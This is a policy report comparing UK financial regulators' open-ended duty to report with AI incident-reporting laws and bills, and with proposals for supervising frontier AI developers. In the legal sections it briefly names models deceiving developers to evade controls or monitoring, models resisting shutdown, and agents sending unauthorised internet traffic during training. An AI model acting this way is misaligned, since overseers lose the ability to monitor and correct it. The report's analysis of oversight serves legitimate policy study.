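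Guidance on what matters can reduce defensive reports, because a firm that follows it has less reason to fear a penalty. The FCA's final rules on operational incidents, which take effect in March 2027, drop the words "could cause" and instead require firms to report when they reasonably believe that an incident poses a risk of serious harm. The FCA refused to set numerical thresholds because firms vary so much in size and type, although it had set some for customer redress.

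Firms should still consider telling the FCA about near misses and less serious incidents through their usual contacts. This separates urgent reports from ordinary ones without asking firms to withhold the ordinary ones.

An informal call is likely to work better for a problem that no guidance describes. The ICO's experience suggests that a short conversation can settle many doubtful cases before anyone writes a formal report. Handling 500 calls a week, at 20 minutes each, would still occupy about five full-time people. A firm also needs a record of what it said and what the regulator replied, because it can't rely much on an official's reassurance if it left out the most important fact.

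Firms may also report more freely if they can change their minds. The FCA will let a firm withdraw an incident report that turns out not to meet the threshold. It also says it will not penalise a firm for reporting a minor incident only after it has become serious.

### Telling firms which reports were useful

A firm that never hears back cannot learn which of its reports were worth sending. The NCA does not routinely tell businesses what became of their suspicious activity reports, because police investigations are sensitive. The FCA and PRA usually have more freedom to give feedback, since a notice under the open-ended duty is mostly about the firm that sent it. A supervisor could tell the firm that a notice was not needed, or that it should report sooner next time. The FCA also plans to publish general lessons from incident reports, which would help firms that have never sent one.

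If supervisors tell a firm that several of its early warnings were unnecessary, the firm may withhold the next one. When giving feedback, supervisors would need to distinguish a poor report from a sensible warning about something that did not happen.

### Charging for useless reports

Takáts suggested charging banks a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less useful. In the example above, a £100 fee would double the cost of reporting, so the fine at which the bank reports everything would rise from £410,000 to £820,000. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee changed behaviour without adding to banks' total costs. He also proposed temporarily exempting banks with good reporting records from fines.

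A fee for reporting would be a poor fit for Principle 11. It would discourage firms from reporting unfamiliar problems of uncertain importance, which are the problems an open-ended duty is meant to reveal. It would also matter more to a small advice firm than to a global bank. A penalty makes more sense for a firm that deliberately hides a serious problem in a long notice, and the FCA already holds firms responsible for communicating clearly.

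An exemption from fines would also be risky if it covered everything a firm failed to report. A narrower exemption could protect only honest, recorded decisions that a matter was too minor to report. The FCA's requirement to show fault already provides some of this protection.

### Sorting reports automatically

Software can reduce the work created by a large number of reports, even if firms don't send fewer. The FCA will collect incident reports through a single online system, and about 90% of firms will use a short form with ten required questions. The FCA expects this to help its staff identify urgent cases and notice when one supplier's failure has affected many firms. CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026) credits a new online portal for suspicious activity reports with improving quality and efficiency, but gives no measurements.

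Automatic sorting works best when the regulator knows in advance which answers matter. If an AI developer reported a strange training result that had harmed nobody, a sorting system built around past incidents might rank it near the bottom. Someone with technical knowledge would still have to read the reports that fit no category.

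## What kind of supervisor does the duty need?

The duty works best when named officials know the firm, understand what it tells them and have the power to act on it. They also have to keep its secrets. Large UK banks have supervisors like this, but most of the firms that owe the duty do not, and neither do AI developers.

### How supervisors shape what a firm should report

It is hard to judge in the abstract what a regulator would "reasonably expect" to hear, but much easier for a bank whose supervisor asked about its backup systems last month. A firm learns something about its regulator's concerns from every question, letter and inspection. The FSA's supervisors had asked Prudential about its plans for Asia, and the PRA had set Standard Chartered a target for its dollar liquidity, so neither firm could easily claim not to know that its regulator cared about the subject.

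Reports from firms also help supervisors decide what to ask next. In *The Prudential Regulation Authority's approach to banking supervision* (2023), the PRA says it tries to intervene early, and that firms should therefore raise possible concerns on their own initiative.

### A large bank's year with the PRA

The PRA sorts banks into four categories by how much disruption they could cause, and tells each bank its category. This gives the bank a rough idea of how much contact to expect. Suppose the invented bank with the faulty backup system is in one of the top two categories.

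In January the bank receives a letter about the whole sector. In its 2026 letter to UK banks and building societies, the PRA listed its priorities as risk management, governance and controls, operational and financial resilience, and data risk. It told firms to read these alongside the feedback on their own business.

During the year, supervisors meet the bank's directors and working-level staff, sometimes to discuss strategy and sometimes to gather information. They may also bring in technical specialists to inspect one part of the business by interviewing staff, reading internal documents and running tests. If they spend a week examining how the bank recovers from computer failures, its engineers learn that the PRA is interested in failed tests as well as actual outages.

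The PRA can also commission a review from an outside expert, whom the law calls a skilled person. It may use the review to diagnose a problem, monitor a known risk, prevent harm or help put something right. A review does not imply that the bank has broken any rules. The PRA (2026) recorded nine such reviews in the quarter to 30 November 2025, five of them about controls and risk management. A review of whether the bank's returns are accurate would show that the PRA wants to know about doubtful figures.

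The PRA brings its findings together at a Periodic Summary Meeting, which the bank does not attend. Supervisors discuss the main risks and agree on a strategy, and their conclusions are challenged by colleagues who do not supervise the bank day to day. The PRA then writes to tell the bank what concerns the PRA most and what it wants done. The bank must make a senior manager responsible for each key risk, and the PRA tells the board how and when it will check the work.

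These meetings used to be annual for larger firms. On 1 March 2026 the PRA began moving them to a two-year cycle, with other regular and ad hoc discussions in between.

Suppose the PRA warns the invented bank in its letter that it might not recover quickly from a data centre failure, and the bank makes its chief operations officer responsible for that risk. If the backup then fails a test, neither the officer nor the bank could plausibly argue that the PRA wouldn't expect to be told.

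The letter can't cover everything, though. If the bank discovers a fraud that the letter does not mention, it still has to report it. Supervisors also keep some of their views to themselves. The PRA uses a five-stage scale to rate how close each bank is to failure, but it does not routinely tell the bank its stage, partly because a leak could make a crisis worse.

### What about firms with no supervisor of their own?

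The FCA has given far fewer than 1 in 100 of its firms this kind of attention. In *Modernising our supervisory model* (2025), it told chief executives that it had closely supervised about 60 to 70 of the largest firms. For the other 38,000 or so, it had looked for harm across groups of firms and responded when harm occurred. Standing, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, described an earlier change under which most FCA firms would have no named supervisor.

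The FCA's notification rules do not fit small firms well. Under *SUP 15.7 Form and method of notification*, oral notice probably does not count if the firm leaves it with anyone other than its usual contact. A small firm of financial advisers may have no contact except the Supervision Hub, which the FCA describes as the first point of contact for firms and consumers. Reporting in writing through the FCA's website would be safer for such a firm.

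A small firm owes the same duty as a large bank but has to use public material to work out what the FCA would expect to be told. It can consult the Handbook's examples, the redress thresholds and the FCA's nine annual sector reports, which replaced its letters to groups of similar firms (*Regulatory Priorities reports*, 2026). The reports explain the FCA's concerns about the sector, but not its concerns about that particular firm. Because the FCA has to show that a firm was at fault, it should arguably expect less of a firm it has never spoken to, at least when the problem is unusual.

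But a report from a small firm may be especially valuable, because the FCA is less likely to discover the problem by itself. The FCA does investigate such firms. Its *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q4* shows that all four expert reviews it commissioned between January and March 2026 concerned firms without dedicated supervision. But it needs a reason to choose them, and its web page *Supervision* lists consumers, MPs and whistleblowers among its sources, as well as firms.

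The PRA has a similar problem with its smallest credit unions, which contact it through a central enquiries team. Software checks their returns for unusual figures, and the PRA generally examines a credit union individually only if the software raises an alert. This is a sensible way to watch hundreds of small lenders, but a new kind of problem may not affect any figure the software checks.

A report also has to reach someone who can understand it. Dame Elizabeth Gloster's independent 2020 review of London Capital & Finance found that members of the public had warned the FCA about the company, but call handlers were not adequately trained to recognise the importance of these warnings and did not always pass them to supervisors. A firm's own notice could get lost in the same way.

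The FCA now wants more firms to have a dedicated contact. It is also replacing the "always on" work programme for its most closely supervised firms with one that varies with risk. A small firm that gains a contact should find the duty easier to apply, while a large firm that sees less of its supervisors may find it a little harder.

### The powers behind the conversation

Supervisors mostly rely on discussion, but a firm takes their questions more seriously because they can act against it if it refuses to cooperate. A bank needs permission to do business, and the PRA can vary that permission or attach requirements to it. The PRA can also demand information and stop a bank from carrying on an activity, even if this forces the bank to change its business model.

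These powers can work much faster than a fine, because a supervisor who learns of a serious risk can restrict the business while there is still time to prevent harm.

When the PRA decides whether to use a formal power, it considers how close the firm is to failure, how far the damage could spread and whether the firm is likely to respond without being compelled. A firm with a record of openness therefore has a better chance of resolving a problem informally. Firms value an informal resolution partly because the PRA normally has to publish some information when it imposes a requirement on its own initiative. It can keep the requirement private if publication would be unfair or threaten the firm's soundness.

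### Keeping the firm's secrets

A firm is more likely to report a valuable secret if officials could go to prison for leaking it. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars the regulators from disclosing confidential information about a firm without the consent of whoever provided it and, if different, the person it concerns. The ban also covers the regulators' current and former staff, the experts they instruct and anyone who gets the information from them. Anyone who breaks it can be imprisoned for up to two years.

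A firm that volunteers an early warning under Principle 11 has the same protection as one that answers a formal demand, because the protection applies whether or not the regulator required the information.

The ban does not cover information that is already lawfully public, or summaries that do not identify anyone. Under section 349, the Treasury can also make regulations that let the FCA and PRA pass confidential information to other public bodies for their official work, and to the Treasury or a Secretary of State "for any purpose".

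These protections would not have removed Prudential's fear of a leak, but an AI developer might worry more about the exceptions that allow lawful disclosure. If it told a regulator about a new training method, the details might reach a minister who was also funding a rival or negotiating to buy the developer's models. A law for AI developers could limit how the government uses such information, as well as who may see it.

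### Does closeness lead to capture?

Supervisors who spend years with a firm may begin to see its problems as the firm does. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Capture would be especially harmful to an open-ended duty, because what a firm must disclose depends on what the regulator would expect to hear. If supervisors showed no interest in bad news, a firm could argue that they did not expect to be told.

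Reviews of UK bank failures found neglect and excessive trust more clearly than capture. The FSA's 2008 review of its work on Northern Rock found that supervisors had too little contact with the bank and did not press its managers about weaknesses in their business model. The PRA and FCA's 2015 report on HBOS, a bank that nearly collapsed in 2008, found that the FSA had put too few resources into supervising large banks and had trusted their managers too much. The FSA's 2011 report on the failure of Royal Bank of Scotland also described political pressure to regulate lightly.

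More contact might have helped at Northern Rock, but it would not by itself have made HBOS's supervisors more sceptical. Both reviews are consistent with keeping supervisors in close contact with firms, provided someone else checks the supervisors' judgement.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from other countries. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who pays the supervisor and who can dismiss them.

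The PRA does fairly well on those questions. Regulated firms fund all of its work, according to its 2025/26 annual report, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot stop paying because it dislikes a decision. The PRA also uses reviewers from outside the supervisory team, which makes it harder for a bank to win over the people who judge it.

These safeguards do less to protect the PRA from pressure on its priorities or its budget. Since 2023 it has had a secondary objective to support the UK's competitiveness and growth. In 2025/26 it cut 55 budgeted posts, or 4%, which implies it had roughly 1,400 before the cut. The committee that runs the PRA concluded that the regulator still had adequate resources. Any government copying the duty would have to pay for a substantial staff as well as write the rule.

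### Who oversees AI developers now?

Three public bodies deal with frontier developers about the safety of their models, but only the EU AI Office has legal powers over the developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and works with the companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

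Some developers have also promised to let in outside evaluators. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to giving them permanent access equal to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work.

| Who | Legal basis | Staff | Access | Can it act? |
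|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary agreements | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Tests models, some before release | Can advise and publish, but not give orders |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | A small unit when founded | Tests models, some before release | Can advise, but not give orders |
| EU AI Office | The EU's AI Act; signing the code is voluntary | More than 125 in 2025, across many kinds of work | Can demand documents and evaluate models | The Commission can require changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines |
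| Outside evaluators | The companies' own commitments | Independent evaluators, not officials | The same as an employee's | Can warn, but not stop anything |

AISI and CAISI have technical staff who could understand an unexpected research result, but a developer decides what to show them. The EU AI Office can require developers to answer questions, but it has to know what to ask. Its powers also concern models on the EU market, so it is less certain to get information about a model that a company uses only for its own research.

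The outside evaluators could see the most. With an employee's access, they might read internal discussions and ask a researcher about a strange result the same day, which few bank supervisors could do. They would also quickly learn which questions to ask, and researchers would learn from those questions what the evaluators expected to be told.

People with access may still fail to recognise a warning. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised internet traffic from AI agents in internal training and tests in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Outside evaluators would need the time and skill to investigate small anomalies, and enough independence to keep asking after the company had lost interest.

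The evaluators also do not work for a government. If their contracts barred them from passing on what they learned, they could know about a dangerous development for months without any public official hearing of it.

### Could supervision begin with a contract?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that Anthropic's plan lacks three things that make bank supervision work: pay that the company does not control, known steps for escalating a concern, and the power to act at the end of those steps. They think a contract could supply all three before any legislature passes a law.

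Under the proposal, developers would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ a team inside each company. The team would take a concern first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The team could halt a few specified kinds of action, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a certain capability level or letting autonomous agents operate outside a secure test environment.

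One historical example is the New York clearing house, where banks settled payments with one another before the Federal Reserve existed. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it and published the findings. It could suspend or expel a bank that failed the examination. Governments later took over this kind of supervision by law.

The comparison is encouraging but incomplete. Expulsion was a serious threat to a bank because it needed the clearing house to do business, but an AI developer could end its contract with the evaluators and carry on training models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could refuse to deal with unsupervised developers. That might work if enough of them took part, but a cloud provider that earns billions from a developer would have a strong reason to keep serving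 it.

They also accept that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing a costly halt could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They think lasting oversight will need licences, compulsory reporting and penalties set by law. Their case rests mainly on analogies with older institutions. Three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

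A contract is more promising for disclosure than for halting work. Telling an evaluator about a surprising result is a much smaller burden on a developer than stopping a training run, so a company has less reason to abandon the agreement. The evaluators and the company would also build a record of what was worth reporting, which legislators could use when writing a statutory duty. Until then, the government would benefit only if the contract let evaluators take serious concerns to officials without the company's permission.

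## What must AI developers report under current law?

Frontier developers must report certain serious incidents under California and EU law, and New York will add a similar duty on 1 January 2027. California and New York also require large developers to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. None of these laws includes an open-ended duty like Principle 11. A developer with something unexpected to report has to check whether it fits a listed trigger, and most of the triggers apply only after serious harm.

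### The three laws

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It covers frontier developers, defined as companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, count as large and have extra duties. Developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The agency must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand more information.

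Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed changes with the legislature that brought the act closer to California's law, and signed them on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

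The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), the department with which MUFG's Tokyo bank held the settlement talks it failed to mention to the PRA. The new office will receive reports, write rules and recover its costs from large developers, which must each name contacts to answer its questions. It cannot itself fine a developer for failing to report an incident, so the state's attorney general has to sue.

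The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice sets the deadlines. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, puts the threshold for these models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show in some other adequate way that they comply with the Act. The guide gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Article 101 of the Act covers fines, and Article 78 covers confidentiality.

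| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer, for models with a link to New York | Signatories to the code; others must comply by other means |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | The new DFS office | European AI Office |
| Which incidents | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
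| How fast | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate deadline |
| Regular reports | Large developers summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose | The same, but the office must agree to a different schedule | A report on each model, including its use in developing other models |
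| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government | Exempt from public records requests; officials may also pass on internal-use summaries | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

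New York's deadline is shorter than California's and can also start earlier. A California developer could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation is complete. In New York, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This is closer to the position the PRA took against Standard Chartered.

### Does somebody have to be hurt?

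Under the California and New York laws, usually yes. Both define a critical safety incident as any of these:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts in training and that determine what the model does.)
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
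- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. On a natural reading, a cyberattack by a model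 that caused $900 million of damage and hurt nobody would not count as a catastrophic risk materialising.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a developer's most capable model. Nobody has been killed or injured, so the theft is not yet a critical safety incident in either state. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only incidents that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Read literally, these provisions would not require the developer to report anything even if it believed the thieves were about to use the model in an attack. The EU code, by contrast, treats the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days even if nobody is hurt.

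Deception is therefore the only trigger in the two state laws that can apply before any harm occurs. It still depends on the developer's judgement of whether the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It also requires a model to have actually deceived its developer, so a researcher's discovery that models could do so is not enough.

### Models that never leave the company

The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and their definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development, storage and use. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

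But developers must publish much of the other information only when they release a model. In both states, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which means making it available to a third party. A company could use a model for its own research for a year without having to publish a report. During that time, the confidential summaries would be the state's main source of information.

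A large developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither law lists what the summary should contain. The summary does not have to state how many researchers use the model, what they use it for or how much it has sped up their work. The developer's published safety framework must describe how it assesses these risks, and the developer must follow that framework. In practice, each developer largely decides what its assessments cover and therefore what the government reads.

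Whether EU law covers internal models is less certain. Kodama and Chen quote the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it uses only for its own research. Once the model is on the EU market, its model report must describe how the company has used it internally, but that use may already have been going on for months.

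### Do the laws mention automated AI research?

Under the two state laws, a developer would have to cover automated AI research in its summaries only if it had assessed that research as a source of catastrophic risk. It might not do so, because a sharp acceleration in research is not itself a weapon, a crime or a loss of control. A company whose models had doubled the pace of its research could honestly conclude that it had no catastrophic risk to report.

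The EU code, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires a model report to describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office should learn from this whether a developer uses a model for AI research. But the code doesn't specify how much detail to give, so one developer might write a sentence and another ten pages.

### The nearest thing to a catch-all

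In California, a large developer must submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, "with written updates, as appropriate". It is unclear whether the updates concern the risks or only the reporting schedule. Even if they concern the risks, they would cover only an assessment of catastrophic risk, whereas Principle 11 covers anything relating to the firm. A large developer must also publish any material change to its safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This would reveal the new policy but not necessarily the discovery that prompted it.

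SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. Like the UK offence of misleading a regulator, this prohibition covers what a company says but does little when a company says nothing.

California also protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection is more flexible than the company's own duty to report because no listed event has to occur first, but staff don't have to report anything.

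New York has the same summaries and two further provisions. First, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it whenever the information in it materially changes. This is of limited use for now because the law lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the office can require more. Second, the office can consider new reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, "including but not limited to" information about what happens after an incident. The wording is broad, but it gives the office a power to add specific triggers, so a developer would not have to report an unforeseen discovery until the office required it.

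California has no comparable power to extend its list. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

The EU code comes closest to an open-ended duty. Under its Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for treating the model's risks as acceptable. This could cover a discovery that nobody anticipated, such as evidence that an important safety test no longer works, and the signatory must judge whether the discovery matters. The duty is still narrower than Principle 11 because it concerns an argument the signatory has already made about a particular model. A general advance in training methods might not trigger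 it, even if the AI Office would want to know.

### How much does silence cost?

A large developer in California has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue, and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in both state laws mention only large developers.

The EU's maximum fine is far higher than the state penalties and, unlike them, rises with the developer's turnover. A developer with worldwide turnover of €10 billion that intentionally or negligently broke the rules could be fined up to €300 million, which is in the range of the largest fines in the UK record.

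### The main bill before Congress

The FRONTIER Act is a proposal for a national system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

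The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adapts California's definition of a critical safety incident, dropping the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control. The developer in the example above would have to report the theft to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. An earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The bill's definitions do not explain what counts as "loss of control", which matters more when no injury is required. A developer could reasonably wonder whether the term covers an AI agent that ignores one instruction.

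Large developers would also send quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The bill defines "large" partly as spending at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and having revenue above $50 million. It would include some companies that spend heavily on research but earn too little to count as large in California. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, so a developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

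The most open-ended part of the bill applies to outside assessors. Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess how well they control catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The organisation could see unredacted records and speak to staff. At least every six months, it would report simultaneously to the developer and the Commerce Department. It would have to describe any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" it found and certify that it had left out nothing material. It could not omit an unfamiliar problem just because the problem was on no list. But it would have to find the problem first, and the developer's researchers would have no matching duty to mention it.

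### Representative Moran's bill

Representative Nathaniel Moran's proposal deals only with reporting. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), he introduced it on 25 June 2026 and it went to the same committee. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a developer would have to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that a reportable event had occurred. The department would decide which models and developers to cover. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) explains that the department would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

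The list of reportable events is much wider than California's. It includes a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, credible attempts to steal weights, and dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks or weapons development, even if nobody has used them. It also includes some near misses that only luck prevented from becoming serious, such as when a model gives workable instructions for a weapon to a user who never meant to build one.

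This bill would also require a developer to report evidence that a model "when unprompted" had shown that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer knew or reasonably believed that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The word "unprompted" could exclude most of the important evidence. Companies automate research by giving models research tasks, so a developer could argue that even very strong results were prompted.

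The bill ends its list with any other capability, incident or combination of circumstances that the Commerce Department "determines, by rulemaking, appropriate". As in New York, the government has to identify a new category before developers must report it. Moran also wants the rules to describe the reportable categories clearly and to minimise "unnecessary ambiguity", which is nearly the opposite of Principle 11's approach.

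His proposal would give reports more protection than the UK does. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, in a civil or criminal case, and governments could not use the information to regulate or penalise the developer. Sending a report would not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. These protections would remove much of the fear that discourages candid reports. The government could still act on the information to prevent harm, punish a failure to report, or bring a case using evidence it had obtained independently. However, an official who learned of a dangerous practice from a report might have to find separate evidence before penalising it. The maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules would be $2 million a day.

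### The draft Anthropic circulated

Anthropic has proposed a bill of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's 16 October account of the confidential text. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have 72 hours from the end of their assessment to report it. The listed risks are a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model evading its developer's controls, on the same scale of harm as in California's law.

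This disclosure trigger is narrow. A risk has to be on the list and imminent, and the deadline starts only when the evaluators have finished. An important research result that posed no immediate danger would not qualify. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which could put existing state reporting duties in doubt. Anthropic said it would revise the text after safety advocates protested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

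### What a fuller list would contain

The list that Charnock and colleagues propose would settle much of what these laws and bills leave open about internal use.

| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; their scores on a few tests relevant to automating AI research; the share of the company's internal AI use that they account for; how their abilities differ from those of public models in areas such as cyberattacks |
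| Usage | Which tasks they do; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety mitigations | What monitoring and other safeguards are in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; how the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits; its rules for staff; which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access |

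Charnock and colleagues accept that the full list would be burdensome and suggest starting with four items: the worrying behaviours a company watches for and its planned responses, the gap between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that a human expert reviews. New York's office could probably demand most of these by rule. Pressure for a federal version is also growing. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

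Some of these facts are commercially sensitive. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power to internal research, for example, might reveal a company's strategy and push its rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only summaries and giving the details in confidence to regulators or trusted outside evaluators.

They also recognise that outsiders would struggle to check the reports. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. The UK cases give reason to doubt this, since the Bank of London sent its regulator forged documents even though an investigator could later compare them with the truth.

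They propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. They leave the meaning of "significant" to future work but discuss one suggestion, that companies report whenever something invalidates their published safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to use. New kinds of sensitive use would be reportable even if the company thought the old safety case covered them. A quarterly report could be short if little had changed, while a large jump in capability would call for a full one. They acknowledge that early reporting relies on developers to monitor themselves and that frequent changes might tempt developers to rush. Requiring early reports would also bring the list closer to the UK approach, because the developer would have to decide which changes were important enough to report.

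## Would an open-ended duty catch AI research developments that lists miss?

An open-ended duty would probably catch some developments that lists miss. In 2026, AI models did several worrying things that no reporting law in force clearly covered. In one case, OpenAI staff saw early signs almost two months before the company told the public. But regularly reported figures are better than an open-ended duty at showing gradual change, and neither method helps much with developments that the developer has not noticed.

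### When is it worth naming an event in advance?

The legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow compared two ways of writing law in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people must do. A standard, such as a duty to drive safely, leaves people to work out what it means in each case. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to study the problem first, but a standard takes more work each time someone applies it. Rules therefore suit events that happen often and look alike, while standards suit rare and varied ones. A listed trigger is a rule in this sense, and an open-ended duty is a standard.

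Suppose a government spends £500,000 researching, consulting on and drafting one new trigger. Each event then costs £1,000 to deal with, because the developer only has to check whether the event fits the trigger. An open-ended duty needs no extra drafting, but each event costs £21,000 in legal advice and discussion. The trigger saves £20,000 per event, so it pays for itself after 25 events.

If something happens 200 times, the trigger costs £700,000 in total and the open-ended duty costs £4.2 million. If it happens once, the trigger costs £501,000 and the duty £21,000.

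A surprising research result may never recur in the same form. If there are 100 possible kinds of surprise, each with a 1 in 20 chance of happening once, triggers for all of them would cost the government £50 million and catch about five events. The open-ended duty would handle those five for £105,000. This comparison understates the duty's advantage, because it assumes that somebody could write down all 100 kinds.

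Part of Kaplow's argument favours lists, though. Rules are easier to find out about than standards, so more people learn what they require and act accordingly. A developer that is unsure what a standard requires may guess in its own favour.

### Starting with principles

Julia Black, another legal scholar, described several paradoxes in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). Principles leave firms free to decide how to comply, but nervous firms may copy one another or follow the guidance to the letter. Firms will not take principles seriously if the regulator never enforces them, but if it enforces them too aggressively, they will want detailed rules. Principles can also build trust between a regulator and its firms, but may work well only where some trust already exists.

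The UK experience fits this fairly well. Firms asked the FCA for thresholds on customer redress, and some worried that other firms would treat the thresholds as a complete guide to what they had to report. The point about trust is the most awkward for AI, because most governments and developers have no history of confidential supervision.

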